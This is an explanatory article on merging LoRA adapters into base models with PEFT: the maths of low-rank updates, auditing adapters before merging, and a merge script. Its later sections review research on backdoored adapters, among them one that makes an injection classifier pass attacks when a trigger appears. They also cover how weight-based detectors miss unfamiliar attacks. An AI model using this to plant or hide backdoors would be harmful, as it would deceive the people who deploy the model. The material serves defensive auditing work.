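# Merging LoRA adapters into base models with PEFT: what changes in the weights and how merged models can be audited

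## What a LoRA adapter is and what merging does to it

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, changes how a large neural network behaves by training a small set of extra weights while the network's original weights stay fixed. Researchers at Microsoft introduced it in 2021, and it is now one of the most common ways to adapt language models and image generators. The extra weights form a LoRA adapter, a file that is usually tiny compared with the model it modifies. Merging adds the adapter's effect to the original weights and saves the result as an ordinary model. The merged model has no separate adapter, which makes it simpler to run but harder to examine.

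### Weight matrices and fine-tuning

A language model consists mostly of weight matrices, which are tables of numbers set during training. At each layer, the model represents a piece of text as a list of numbers, x, and multiplies it by the layer's matrix W to get a new list, Wx. Each number in Wx is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, using one row of W as the weights. If W has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and x is (1, 1), then Wx is (3, 3). A matrix with 4096 rows and 4096 columns works the same way but has 16,777,216 weights.

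Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task or style. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each new version is as large as the original. GPT-3, the OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, took up 350 GB, and *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) estimated that 100 fine-tuned copies would take up about 35 TB. With the paper's method, the same 100 versions would take up about 354 GB, made up of one copy of the model and 100 adapters of 35 MB each.

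### The update ΔW = sBA

LoRA freezes W and learns a change to it. The frozen model is the base model, and the change to one of its matrices is the update:

ΔW = sBA

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, so BA has the same shape as W. The rank r is normally far smaller than d or k, and the scaling s is a single fixed number.

In the product BA, A is applied first. It reduces the k inputs to r numbers, and B then maps those r numbers to d outputs, so the adapter's whole effect at that layer depends on r numbers. For example, suppose r = 1, B is the column (1, 2), A is the row (2, 1) and s = 2. Then BA has the rows (2, 1) and (4, 2), and ΔW has the rows (4, 2) and (8, 4). The second row is twice the first, so for any input, this update can change the output only along the direction (1, 2). This is what it means for a matrix to have rank 1. An update of rank 16 can change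 the output along sixteen independent directions. The configured rank is a maximum, and most of a trained update's effect may be in fewer directions.

Training normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the update is zero and the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base model. Training then changes only A and B.

For a 4096 by 4096 weight matrix W and an adapter of rank 16, A and B hold 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is 1/128 of the 16,777,216 entries in W. Their product BA is the same size as W, so merging can change every entry. But the change has rank at most 16, and an auditor who has the base model can look for that low-rank structure.

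The scaling factor s depends on a constant, alpha, chosen by the person who sets up the training. In the original method, s = alpha/r. *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (Kalajdzievski, 2023) argues that this divides by too much at high ranks. It proves that, in the limit of large r, learning stays stable only if the scaling shrinks in proportion to 1/√r, and proposes s = alpha/√r. Kalajdzievski then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on 20,000 instruction examples at ranks from 4 to 2048. Higher ranks reached a lower loss (the error that training tries to reduce) with the new scaling, whereas with the original scaling all ranks ended at a similar loss and some of the larger ones did slightly worse.

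Both rules are in use. With rank 16 and alpha 16, the first gives s = 1 and the second gives s = 4, so the same A and B produce an update four times larger under the second rule. Someone who has A and B but not the configuration knows the directions of the update but not its size.

Notation also varies between papers. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, swap the letters and write the product as AB. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) gives the merged matrix as W + BA, without scaling. Hu and colleagues' definitions imply the order sBA. He, Ye and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments on 20 LoRA variants and found that plain LoRA, with well-chosen settings, matched or beat most of them, so it is a reasonable default to have in mind.

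### Measuring an update: Frobenius norm and SVD

Two pieces of standard mathematics describe how big an update is and how it is built.

The Frobenius norm measures the size of a matrix. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the small update with rows (4, 2) and (8, 4), the squares are 16, 4, 64 and 16, which add up to 100, so the norm is 10.

The singular value decomposition, or SVD, writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices ordered by size, each acting along directions at right angles to the others. The matrix W from above, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), splits into two parts:

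- a part with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5), of size 3
- a part with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), of size 1

The sizes 3 and 1 are the singular values of W. Their squares add up to 10, which is the square of W's Frobenius norm. The rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values above zero, so W has rank 2. The small update has only one singular value above zero, equal to 10, so its rank is 1.

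Hu and colleagues compared a rank-4 LoRA update with the base matrix it modified, the query matrix (one of the matrices in the model's attention mechanism) from the 48th of GPT-3's 96 layers. The base matrix had a Frobenius norm of 61.95, and the update had a norm of 6.91, about 11% as large. They then measured how strongly the base matrix already acted along the update's four directions. The result was 0.32, compared with 0.02 for four random directions and 21.67 for the base matrix's four strongest. The adapter had therefore amplified directions that were present but faint in the base matrix, by a factor of about 21.5, rather than reinforcing the strongest ones.

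This result comes from one matrix in one model, and the amplification was smaller at rank 64. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that an update with a small norm has a small effect, since an update can be small relative to the whole matrix but much larger than the original weights along the few directions where it acts.

An adapter may also need to change the weights in only a few directions. On WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries, GPT-3 with adapters on its query and value matrices scored 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64, with random variation of about half a point. Hu and colleagues did not expect a small rank to be enough for every task. For example, adapting a model to a language it had not been trained on might need a much higher rank.

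### Why the merged layer computes the same thing

While the adapter is separate, the layer computes two products and adds them:

Wx + sBAx

Merging computes the sum of the matrices once, stores it in place of W, and leaves a single product:

(W + sBA)x

In exact arithmetic these are equal for every x, because multiplication distributes over addition. In the running example, with x = (1, 1), the base part gives (3, 3). In the adapter, A turns x into 3, B turns 3 into (3, 6), and the scaling doubles that to (6, 12). The total is (9, 15). The merged matrix has the rows (6, 3) and (9, 6), so it also maps x to (9, 15). If every adapted layer returns the same output as before merging, the whole model does too.

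The equality depends on LoRA's design. *Scaling Sparse Fine-Tuning to Large Language Models* (2024) explains that LoRA can merge because its two matrices run alongside W with no nonlinearity between them. The older bottleneck adapter also compresses its input and expands it again, but it sits after the existing layer and has a nonlinear function in the middle, so it can't be merged the same way.

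The merged and unmerged models are equivalent only when dropout is off, as it is in normal use. Many LoRA layers use dropout during training, which randomly sets some of the adapter's inputs to zero. Even with dropout off, the two models can differ slightly because merging rounds the weights to the limited precision at which computers store them.

### The PEFT library

PEFT (Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning) is an open-source Python library from Hugging Face. It implements LoRA and many related methods, and it works with Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models. The *peft* page on piwheels lists releases from January 2023 to version 0.20.0, dated 28 July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Quicktour*, PEFT replaces each targeted layer with a wrapper that keeps the original layer frozen and adds new trainable weights next to it. Saving writes only the new weights and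 a configuration file. For OPT-350m, a small model, the adapter takes about 6 MB and the full model about 700 MB. PEFT can also merge the adapter into the base model, either reversibly in memory, which keeps the adapter weights, or permanently, which removes them and the wrappers.

### Why people merge, and what they give up

People usually merge adapters for speed. Hu and colleagues presented it as a main advantage of LoRA over bottleneck adapters that LoRA adds no latency (waiting time per response). On GPT-2 medium, with short inputs processed one at a time, bottleneck adapters slowed a forward pass by 21% to 30%. A merged LoRA model avoids this slowdown because it does exactly as much arithmetic as the base model.

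It is less clear how much an unmerged LoRA adapter slows inference. *HM3* (2024), a paper on combining classifiers, calls the effect on latency negligible because the hardware can compute the extra products in parallel. He et al. stress that the extra arithmetic is real and most noticeable on a single GPU. Both can be true, because extra arithmetic doesn't always add latency. The case for merging is clearest in mixture-of-experts models, which split a layer into many sub-networks, or experts, and use only a few for each word. Hugging Face's *LoRA* guide warns that PEFT computes the adapter's contribution for every expert, including the unused ones. This can slow the model substantially, so the guide recommends merging.

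Convenience probably matters as much. According to Hugging Face's *Tuners* reference, the permanently merged model has the same architecture as the base model. It is one ordinary checkpoint, so users can't lose the adapter or attach it to the wrong base. The course page *merging lora weights* adds that the merged model loads in serving software that doesn't support adapters.

The main loss from merging is control over the adapter. In PyTorch's torchtune library, the LoRA layer first computes the base output. It returns that output unchanged if the adapter is disabled, and otherwise adds the scaled adapter term. A user can therefore get the base model's answer to any prompt by disabling the adapter, which is no longer possible once the layer is merged. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* guide also describes activating one of several adapters and replacing an adapter's weights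 in a running model. When the adapter is stored separately, an inspector can open its file alone and see which layers it modifies and at what rank.

Merging also loses the storage saving, because each merged version is a full-size model. For anyone with many adapters, this can be reason enough not to merge. *S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system that serves thousands of unmerged adapters from a single base model at the same time.

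Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting BA from the merged weights undoes a merge. This requires the adapter, so someone who receives only the merged checkpoint can't do it.

### Three questions an auditor may ask

Someone who receives a merged model may want to know what changed in the weights, what changed in the model's behaviour, or which adapter caused a given change. These questions are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence.

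An auditor can find what changed in the weights by subtracting the base matrix from the merged one. After a single merge, the difference is sBA, apart from rounding error. The subtraction requires the right base model, because the merged matrix alone doesn't determine W and ΔW. The merged matrix in the example, with rows (6, 3) and (9, 6), is also the sum of countless other pairs of matrices. Even an exact subtraction doesn't recover the original A and B. Doubling B and halving A leaves their product unchanged, so many different adapter files produce the same merged model. The model behaves the same whichever of these files was used, since only the product affects the output, but the auditor can't tell from the weights which one it was.

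To find changes in behaviour, an auditor runs the merged model and the base model on the same inputs and compares the outputs. Before the merge, one copy is enough, because Hugging Face's *Models* reference documents a command that turns the adapter off for this purpose. After the merge, the auditor needs a separate copy of the base model. The comparison covers only the inputs tested, so even thousands of ordinary prompts can miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. The weight difference shows that something changed, but it is hard to tell from a table of 16 million small numbers what the model will do.

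Attribution, deciding which adapter is responsible, is the hardest of the three once several adapters have been merged into one model, because the merged weights contain only their combined effect. Even with a single adapter, an exact match between the weight difference and a known adapter shows only where the weight change came from. If the merged model does something objectionable, the auditor still has to run the base model to find out whether it already did the same thing.

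## Checking an adapter before it is merged

An adapter is easiest to inspect before the merge, while its update is still in a separate file and A and B give that update exactly. One mathematics adapter discussed below is 13 MB, while the eight-billion-weight model it modifies is about 16 GB. After a merge, an auditor can recover the update only approximately, by subtracting one full-size model from another, and the difference combines the updates from all the adapters in the merge.

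Much of the evidence on what checking adapters before merging finds comes from *Audit Before You Merge*, by Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026). They checked public adapters for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, merged them, and measured how much of the apparent damage from merging came from faulty adapters. Their audit checks that the adapter names the intended base model and that its update is not close to zero. Neither check requires running the model.

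### The base model

An adapter is trained for one particular set of weights. Two versions of a model often have matrices of the same shape, so an adapter for one version loads into the other without an error. A check before merging therefore compares the base model named in the `base_model_name_or_path` field of the adapter's configuration file with the model that will receive the merge.

One adapter's page on the Hugging Face Hub, the public site where people share models and adapters, described it as compatible with Llama 3.1, but its configuration file named Llama 3. Of four candidate adapters for Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, two named v0.1 or v0.2 instead.

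The base model declared in the field can be wrong, so Aharon and colleagues tried a test that does not rely on it. They ran ten short prompts through the base model with and without each adapter and compared the predicted next words. The mismatched Llama 3 adapter changed the top prediction on two prompts, and the four sound adapters changed it on two to four, so the test did not distinguish the mismatched adapter from the others. Only the name comparison caught it. A hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents) can confirm that the auditor has the intended base model, but not which base the adapter's maker used.

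Comparing names can also reject good adapters. The study used NousResearch's re-upload of Llama 3.1, so a literal comparison would reject an adapter that named Meta's original. If the names differ, it is worth comparing the hashes of the two base models before discarding the adapter.

### The size of the update

The size check combines the Frobenius norms of all the adapter's updates into one number:

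total norm = √( Σ ‖sBA‖² )

The total norm is the square root of the sum of the squared norms of the updates to every matrix the adapter changes. If an adapter changes two matrices, and the updates have norms 3 and 4, its total norm is 5. The check uses the product sBA because different pairs of A and B can give the same update.

You can compute the norm of BA without building the full product. Its square equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of (BᵀB)(AAᵀ), where BᵀB and AAᵀ are both only r × r. For the small adapter in the previous section, with B = (1, 2), A = (2, 1) and s = 2, each of these matrices is the single number 5. Their product is 25, so the norm of BA is 5, and scaling by s gives 10, the same norm as before.

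Aharon and colleagues require an adapter to have a total norm above 1.0. A supposed coding adapter for Llama 3.1 had a norm of 0.02. It left the top prediction unchanged on all ten prompts and changed every benchmark score by less than half a percentage point. Its file was 160 MB, twelve times the size of the mathematics adapter's, which had a norm of 16.6. Merging it with three other adapters would have had nearly the same effect as merging those three alone.

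The threshold of 1.0 is somewhat arbitrary. The paper states that any value from 0.1 to 1.5 would lead to the same decisions, but one of the four accepted adapters has a norm of 1.07 and would fail at 1.5. The total norm also tends to grow with the number of adapted matrices, so 1.0 may not suit another model. The check reliably finds updates that are practically empty, but it does not find harmful ones. The Llama 3 adapter had a norm of 46, well above the threshold, and both mismatched Mistral adapters would also have passed.

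To see how common these faults are, the researchers searched the Hub for adapters for the same two models and drew 40 at random for each. Six of the 80 (7.5%) passed, all of them for Llama. Eighteen would not load. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 listed a different base model and 11 had a near-zero norm. In samples of 40 adapters for each of three other models, 7.5% to 12.5% passed.

The 7.5% figure estimates how often someone who searches the Hub for a model's name and picks a result at random would get an adapter that passes this audit for that exact model. It doesn't mean that 92.5% of public adapters are broken, because an adapter for Mistral v0.2 fails the audit even if it works perfectly on v0.2, and the sample follows the Hub's search ranking instead of covering all uploads.

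### The configuration

The rest of the configuration file is also worth reading because it gives the rank, alpha and scaling rule, which an auditor needs to calculate the size of the update correctly. The list of target modules shows which matrices the adapter changes. It also determines which screening tools apply, because a detector that covers only attention matrices can't assess changes elsewhere.

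Some adapters modify the embedding or output layer, which has one row for each token in the model's vocabulary. Aharon and colleagues check that the dimensions of these modified layers match the base model's vocabulary. They also compare any tokenizer files in the adapter's folder with the base model's (the tokenizer splits text into tokens). Of their six Llama candidates, only the near-empty coding adapter raised a warning.

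### Running each adapter alone

An adapter can pass all of these checks and still perform badly. A single-adapter reference evaluation runs the base model with one adapter attached and compares its scores with those of the base model alone. Without this evaluation, a tester who sees a merged model perform badly can't tell whether the merge caused the problem or an adapter was already harmful.

The study used three main benchmarks: GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics word problems), HumanEval (164 programming tasks) and MATH-500 (500 harder mathematics problems). The four Llama adapters that passed the audit did not do well:

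- The mathematics adapter raised MATH-500 from 15.4% to 16.4% but lowered GSM8K from 70.7% to 66.0%.
- The coding adapter lowered HumanEval from 62.8% to 59.8%.
- The general language adapter raised TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, from 53.1% to 55.7%, and lowered GSM8K to 65.4%.
- The medical adapter scored 72.3% on GSM8K, a change within the noise. The researchers did not test it on medicine.

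The paper presents the mathematics adapter's gain on MATH-500 as its one clear improvement, but that gain is smaller than the standard error of 1.6 points. So there is little evidence that any of the four adapters was worth merging.

These results also show that an adapter's norm is a poor guide to how much harm it does. The mathematics and language adapters lowered GSM8K scores by similar amounts, 4.7 and 5.3 points, although one had a norm of 16.6 and the other 1.07. On Mistral, a function-calling adapter that passed both audit checks lowered the GSM8K score by 13.3 points on its own.

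### What happened when the adapters were merged

Aharon and colleagues then merged the four Llama adapters in several ways. The naive merge adds every update at full strength. Task Arithmetic multiplies each update by a coefficient, here 0.5. MagMax keeps the largest change to each weight. TIES and DARE remove parts of the updates before combining them. The last row shows a merge that subtracts half of the mathematics update.

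| Method | GSM8K | HumanEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no merge | 70.7% | 62.8% | 15.4% |
| Naive merge | 60.3% | 44.5% | 14.2% |
| Task Arithmetic, 0.5 | 70.5% | 56.1% | 17.0% |
| TIES | 71.2% | 54.3% | 17.2% |
| DARE | 62.2% | 45.7% | 14.4% |
| MagMax | 68.5% | 52.4% | 16.8% |
| Mathematics adapter at −0.5, others at 1 | 67.2% | 55.5% | 15.0% |

Standard errors are about 1.3 points on GSM8K, 3.9 on HumanEval and 1.6 on MATH-500. The naive merge clearly hurts performance, while Task Arithmetic and TIES keep the GSM8K score at the base model's level. Every method scores below the base model on HumanEval. The gap between the naive merge and both Task Arithmetic and TIES persisted across three random seeds and when the model sampled its answers instead of always choosing the most likely token. On Mistral, with only two adapters, Task Arithmetic again stayed close to the base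 score (49.2% against 49.8%), while the naive merge fell to 44.7% and DARE to 41.9%.

The naive merge's losses may come from the individual adapters rather than from interference between them. Alone, the coding, mathematics, language and medical adapters changed GSM8K scores by about −2.2, −4.7, −5.3 and +1.6 points. These changes add up to −10.6 points, and the naive merge lost 10.5, though the scores are noisy enough that the close match may be partly luck.

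#### One bad adapter in the mix

In a later run, the naive merge of the four accepted adapters lowered the GSM8K score by 9.2 points. The researchers attribute the small difference from the table to updated testing software. When they replaced the coding and medical adapters with the two that had failed the audit, the near-empty one and the Llama 3 one, the drop grew to 21.7 points.

Further runs showed that the Llama 3 adapter caused almost all of this loss. Adding the near-empty adapter to the accepted four lowered the score by another 0.3 points. Adding the Llama 3 adapter instead lowered it by another 23.4, for a total loss of 32.7. Without the audit, researchers could easily have reported this as a failure of merging.

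The experiment does not prove that the wrong base caused the damage, because the researchers never ran this adapter on Llama 3, its intended base. The adapter's norm was almost three times that of the largest accepted adapter, so it might damage Llama 3 too.

The paper also tests a merge that removes from each new update any output directions the earlier updates already use. It scored 63.5% on the accepted set and 52.3% with the two failed adapters swapped in. Here the audit raised the score by 11 points, while the merge method improved on naive merging by only two or three. But Task Arithmetic gained about ten points over the naive merge on the accepted set, nearly as much as the audit did, so the paper's broader conclusion that checking adapters matters more than the choice of merge method goes too far.

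#### A negative coefficient

The negative coefficient came from a search on 200 GSM8K training questions. For each adapter in turn, the researchers tried coefficients of −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The best combination subtracted half of the mathematics update and added the other three in full, which raised the score on those questions from 40.5% to 49.0%. On the full tests, this merge scored higher than the naive merge on all three benchmarks. It scored below Task Arithmetic and TIES on GSM8K and MATH-500, and about the same as both on HumanEval.

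The search looks unreliable. According to the paper's description, the winning combination should appear three times in the results, and its listed scores vary widely, at 49%, 47% and 34%. The full-test gain of 6.9 points on GSM8K is better evidence, but the paper gives no full-test score without the mathematics adapter, so it isn't clear that subtracting the adapter is better than leaving it out.

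The authors present this as a lead for further work, not as a recommended method. They also note that they merged models from only two families, with seven to eight billion weights, and mostly used the merge methods' default settings. Most importantly, they caution that an adapter can pass the audit and still be weak or carry a backdoor.

### Screening for backdoors from the weights

Ordinary evaluation is poorly suited to finding backdoors because a backdoored adapter behaves normally until its trigger appears. Several research teams have therefore tried to recognise these adapters from their weights. They collect clean and backdoored adapters, summarise each as a list of numbers, and train a classifier to distinguish them. For *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on the raw weight updates and released a benchmark of 13,300 adapters. The network's accuracy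 was close to 100% in most tests.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, use far fewer numbers. They look at the four attention projections, the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention mechanism, and compute five statistics for each update:

- the largest singular value
- the Frobenius norm
- the concentration, which is the largest singular value divided by the sum of them all
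- the entropy, −Σ p log p, where each p is one singular value's share of that sum
- the kurtosis of the matrix entries, which is high when a few entries are unusually large

If an update has singular values of 3 and 1, its concentration is 0.75 and its entropy is about 0.56. If the values are 2 and 2, the concentration is 0.5 and the entropy is about 0.69. The researchers expected a backdoor to put more of the update into one direction, because a backdoor is a simple link from trigger to response. This would raise the concentration and lower the entropy.

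Four projections with five statistics each give 20 numbers per adapter. A logistic regression multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the adapter is backdoored. Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B each had a separate detector. Each detector used 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for training and for setting the decision threshold. All three detectors then correctly classified every adapter in a held-out test of 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters.

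The test adapters were new, but the backdoored ones used the same two kinds of trigger as the training set, and the clean ones came from four of the same eight datasets. The experiments applied LoRA to a single layer at one rank, whereas the Llama 3.1 8B model in the merging study has 224 matrices that an adapter can target. None of the 50 clean adapters caused a false alarm, but that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%, or 600 false alarms among 10,000 harmless adapters.

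### A norm statistic and a behavioural test

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) found a different signal. The adapters turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a classifier for prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a model's instructions. The backdoor made the classifier label an injection as harmless when the trigger was present. The study compared 4 clean and 30 backdoored adapters, all of rank 16 and trained for the same task.

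For each of the 196 adapted matrices, Lelle divided the Frobenius norm of BA by the square root of the number of entries, and took the standard deviation of the results across the matrices. The backdoored adapters all had higher values than the clean ones, but the margin was small. The highest clean value was 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ and the lowest backdoored value was 1.062 × 10⁻⁴. He set the threshold on these 34 adapters, so the perfect result did not come from a separate test set.

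The statistic was much less accurate on Qwen 2.5 7B, where Lelle had 4 clean and 19 backdoored adapters. Researchers usually evaluate such detectors by AUC, the probability that a random backdoored adapter gets a higher score than a random clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC fell from 1.00 to about 0.65, because the random starting point of training affected the norms more than the backdoor did. The threshold set at rank 16 also failed at other ranks, missing every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagging every clean one at rank 32.

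Lelle's concentration measures performed near chance on the 1.5B model, while his norm measures worked well. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with norms among their weakest statistics. The two studies used different models, tasks and adapted layers, so neither result refutes the other. But backdoors seem unlikely to leave one common mark on the weights.

Lelle also built a behavioural detector, which runs the adapter. It places each of 21 phrases in front of known injections and records how often the classifier labels the injections harmless. It then computes two scores, the average rate over all the phrases and the gap between the highest rate and that average. A large gap means one phrase has an unusual effect.

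When the list included phrases that resembled the trigger, either score separated all 34 adapters into clean and backdoored, even if the trigger itself was not on the list. Without any similar phrase, the gap detected 25 of the 30 backdoored adapters and the average detected 26, with no false alarms. The same thresholds also worked in small tests on Qwen 2.5 7B (one clean adapter and six backdoored) and Llama 3.2 1B (one clean and three backdoored). A second trigger was harder to find, and when no phrase resembled it, the gap no longer separated clean from backdoored adapters and the average clearly flagged only two of three. The tester also needs to know the adapter's task and be able to recognise a wrong answer.

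### Why a trained detector can miss an unfamiliar attack

A classifier learns whatever separates the groups in its training set, which may be a side effect of how those particular adapters were made. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) gives an extreme example. None of its 38 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B contained a deliberate backdoor, but a classifier perfectly separated the healthy ones from those whose training rewarded the worse of two answers.

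Paul then tested the classifier on adapters he had altered without training, by calculating a direction from the model's internal activity and writing it directly into A and B. The AUC was 0.00, because the classifier scored all of them as healthier than every adapter it had learned to flag. These adapters were too damaged to produce coherent text, so they are not a realistic way to evade detection. Still, the classifier had evidently learned to recognise one way of making adapters, so its score could not serve as a general measure of harm.

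In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) trained backdoor detectors on three kinds of attack from Sun and colleagues' benchmark and tested them on a fourth. The PEFTGuard network averaged an AUC of 0.84, although a 24-hour limit cut its training short. A five-statistic version of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' method averaged 0.47, about the same as guessing. This version differs from the 20-number detector, and the benchmark includes only query and value updates. The five-statistic version scored 0.41 on one attack even after training on that attack, so unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain its poor results.

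Pitzalis and colleagues' own detector computes its statistics separately for each attention head, one of the parallel parts of an attention layer. Its AUC averaged 0.94 on the unseen attacks but fell to 0.64 on one unfamiliar attack in a broader test. The detector also did poorly on adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant that gives different matrices different ranks, when its training set contained none of them. Its AUC on those adapters was 0.26, which means it tended to rank clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones.

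A low score from any of these detectors is therefore weak evidence that an adapter is safe, especially if its base model, rank or training method differs from those in the detector's training set. Asking a language model to review summaries of the weights is unreliable, since one model used this way missed backdoored adapters. An attacker may also know how the detector works. Sun and colleagues report that their network withstood five kinds of deliberate perturbation, but neither Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues nor Pitzalis and colleagues tested their detectors against an attacker who shapes the update to look ordinary.

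## Merging one adapter with PEFT, step by step

Merging an adapter in PEFT takes a single call. Most of the work is in making sure, before and after that call, that the right weights are merged and that the saved model behaves like the base model with the adapter attached.

### The procedure in code

The script below uses the example from Hugging Face's *LoRA* guide, which pairs the base model Mistral 7B with an adapter called zephyr-7b-sft-lora. The script compares logits, the scores a model gives each possible next token.

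```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer
from peft import PeftModel

base_id = "mistralai/Mistral-7B-v0.1"
adapter_id = "alignment-handbook/zephyr-7b-sft-lora"

# 1. Load the base model and attach the adapter
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(base_id)
base = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(base_id, dtype=torch.float32)
model = PeftModel.from_pretrained(base, adapter_id)
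model.eval()

# 2. Record outputs with the adapter off, then on
inputs = tokenizer("The capital of France is", return_tensors="pt")
with torch.no_grad():
    with model.disable_adapter():
        base_out = model(**inputs).logits
    adapted_out = model(**inputs).logits

# 3. Merge and save
merged = model.merge_and_unload(safe_merge=True)
merged.save_pretrained("merged-model")
tokenizer.save_pretrained("merged-model")

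# 4. Reload the saved model and compare
del base, model, merged
reloaded = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("merged-model", dtype=torch.float32)
reloaded.eval()
with torch.no_grad():
    merged_out = reloaded(**inputs).logits

print((merged_out - adapted_out).abs().max())  # should be close to 0
print((merged_out - base_out).abs().max())     # should be clearly above 0
```

The float32 format uses four bytes per weight, so the base model alone needs about 28 GB of memory. BF16 needs half as much but rounds more coarsely, which makes the final comparison harder to interpret. Starting from an ordinary copy of the base is also simpler than starting from one compressed to 4 bits. In *Do I need to dequantization before merging the qlora*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user expanded a compressed model by hand, but the merge then failed because PEFT's code looked for compression data that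 the weights no longer had.

The first printed number shows whether the saved model reproduces the adapted one. If the second is zero, the saved model is just the base model. A single prompt catches gross errors, but a serious comparison needs many more.

### What each PEFT function does

In the discussion of a 2024 change to PEFT by snarayan21, *Decrease memory usage of merge_and_unload*, a maintainer quoted the line of source code that added the update to a layer's weights:

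```python
base_layer.weight.data = base_layer.weight.data + delta_weight
```

Here `delta_weight` is the full matrix sBA. This form of the addition briefly needs memory for a second copy of the weight matrix, so the maintainer supported returning to the method in earlier versions of PEFT, which added the update directly into the existing matrix.

PEFT has four functions for merging an adapter, reversing the merge and removing the adapter:

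| Function | Base weights in memory | A and B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `merge_adapter()` | become W + sBA | stay in memory | the same PEFT model, now merged |
| `unmerge_adapter()` | go back to W, apart from rounding | stay in memory | the same PEFT model, now unmerged |
| `merge_and_unload()` | become W + sBA | removed | an ordinary model, which you must assign |
| `unload()` | do not change | removed | the base model, which you must assign |

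The last two functions return the cleaned-up model, and Hugging Face's *Tuners* reference says that neither is an "in-place operation". If you call `model.merge_and_unload()` without assigning the result to a variable such as `merged`, you discard the returned model, and `model` still refers to the PEFT object.

Merging adds the update directly to the base layer's own weights, so it changes the original base model in memory even though the operation is described as "not in-place". This is why the script records the base outputs before merging. Anyone who needs the base model afterwards should load a fresh copy.

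`merge_adapter()` suits someone who wants the speed of a merged model temporarily and plans to switch back. It is not a way to produce a merged checkpoint, because saving a PEFT model writes only the adapter. Before a merge, PEFT can run different adapters on different prompts in the same batch, with the name `__base__` standing for no adapter. This lets a tester send the same prompt through the base and adapted models together, but it doesn't work while an adapter is merged. `unload()` only removes PEFT's modules, so it is safest to call `unmerge_adapter()` first if you want the base weights back.

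Both merging functions merge every active adapter by default. If someone has loaded two adapters and activated one, the functions merge only the active one, and `merge_and_unload()` then discards the other. Passing `adapter_names` specifies which adapters to merge.

The `safe_merge` option, which is off by default, adds the adapter's update to a copy of the weights and checks the result for NaNs before replacing the originals. A NaN ("not a number") results from an invalid calculation, and one NaN in a weight matrix can spread through all the model's outputs. The check doesn't test whether the adapter was trained for this base model or whether the merged model works well.

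### What the saved checkpoint no longer contains

An unmerged adapter folder contains the weights in `adapter_model.safetensors` and the settings in `adapter_config.json`. After `merge_and_unload()`, the saved folder contains a complete model with the same kinds of weight matrices as the base. The following are gone:

- the adapter's name, and any sign of how many adapters went into the merge
- the matrices A and B
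- the rank, alpha and scaling rule
- the list of modules that the adapter targeted
- the field naming the base model for which someone trained the adapter
- the boundary between the old weights and the new ones

Someone with the right base model can subtract its weights from the merged weights to recover the adapter's update, apart from rounding, and can often estimate the update's rank from the result. But the adapter's name and settings are lost unless the person who merges the model records them elsewhere.

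### What else may have changed

The formula W + sBA describes the matrices that LoRA targets. An adapter's configuration can also make other parts of the model trainable, and the merged checkpoint includes any changes to them.

**Biases.** Many layers add a fixed list of numbers, the bias, after multiplying by W. The `bias` setting is normally `none`, but `all` and `lora_only` let training change these numbers. According to the *LoRA* guide, disabling an adapter trained this way does not restore the base model's output. The `base_out` values in the script would then be wrong, and the tester would need a separate copy of the base model. Another setting, `lora_bias`, adds a bias to B. This bias doesn't depend on the input, so merging has to add it to the layer's bias rather than to W.

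The `modules_to_save` setting lists layers that train in full alongside the adapter. A common example is the output layer of a model being turned into a classifier. According to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* guide, all the parameters in these layers update, so their difference from the base model need not be low-rank, whatever the adapter's rank.

The `trainable_token_indices` setting changes only chosen rows of the embedding table, while an ordinary LoRA update to the table can change all of them. Adding new tokens may also enlarge the table, so that the merged and base matrices have different shapes. An auditor can still subtract the base rows from the matching merged rows. New tokens are also a reason to save the tokenizer with the merged model, as the script does.

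Many language models tie the input embedding (`embed_tokens`) to the output layer (`lm_head`), so both use the same table of weights. Training can give the two layers different updates, and a single table can't hold both. For example, if a shared entry is 5, the embedding's update adds 1 and the output layer's adds 3, the merged model needs 6 in the embedding and 8 in the output layer. Adding both updates to the shared entry gives 9 in each. The GitHub user www-spam proposed in *fix: auto-untie word embeddings on merge_and_unload when both are adapted* that PEFT separate the layers automatically in this case.

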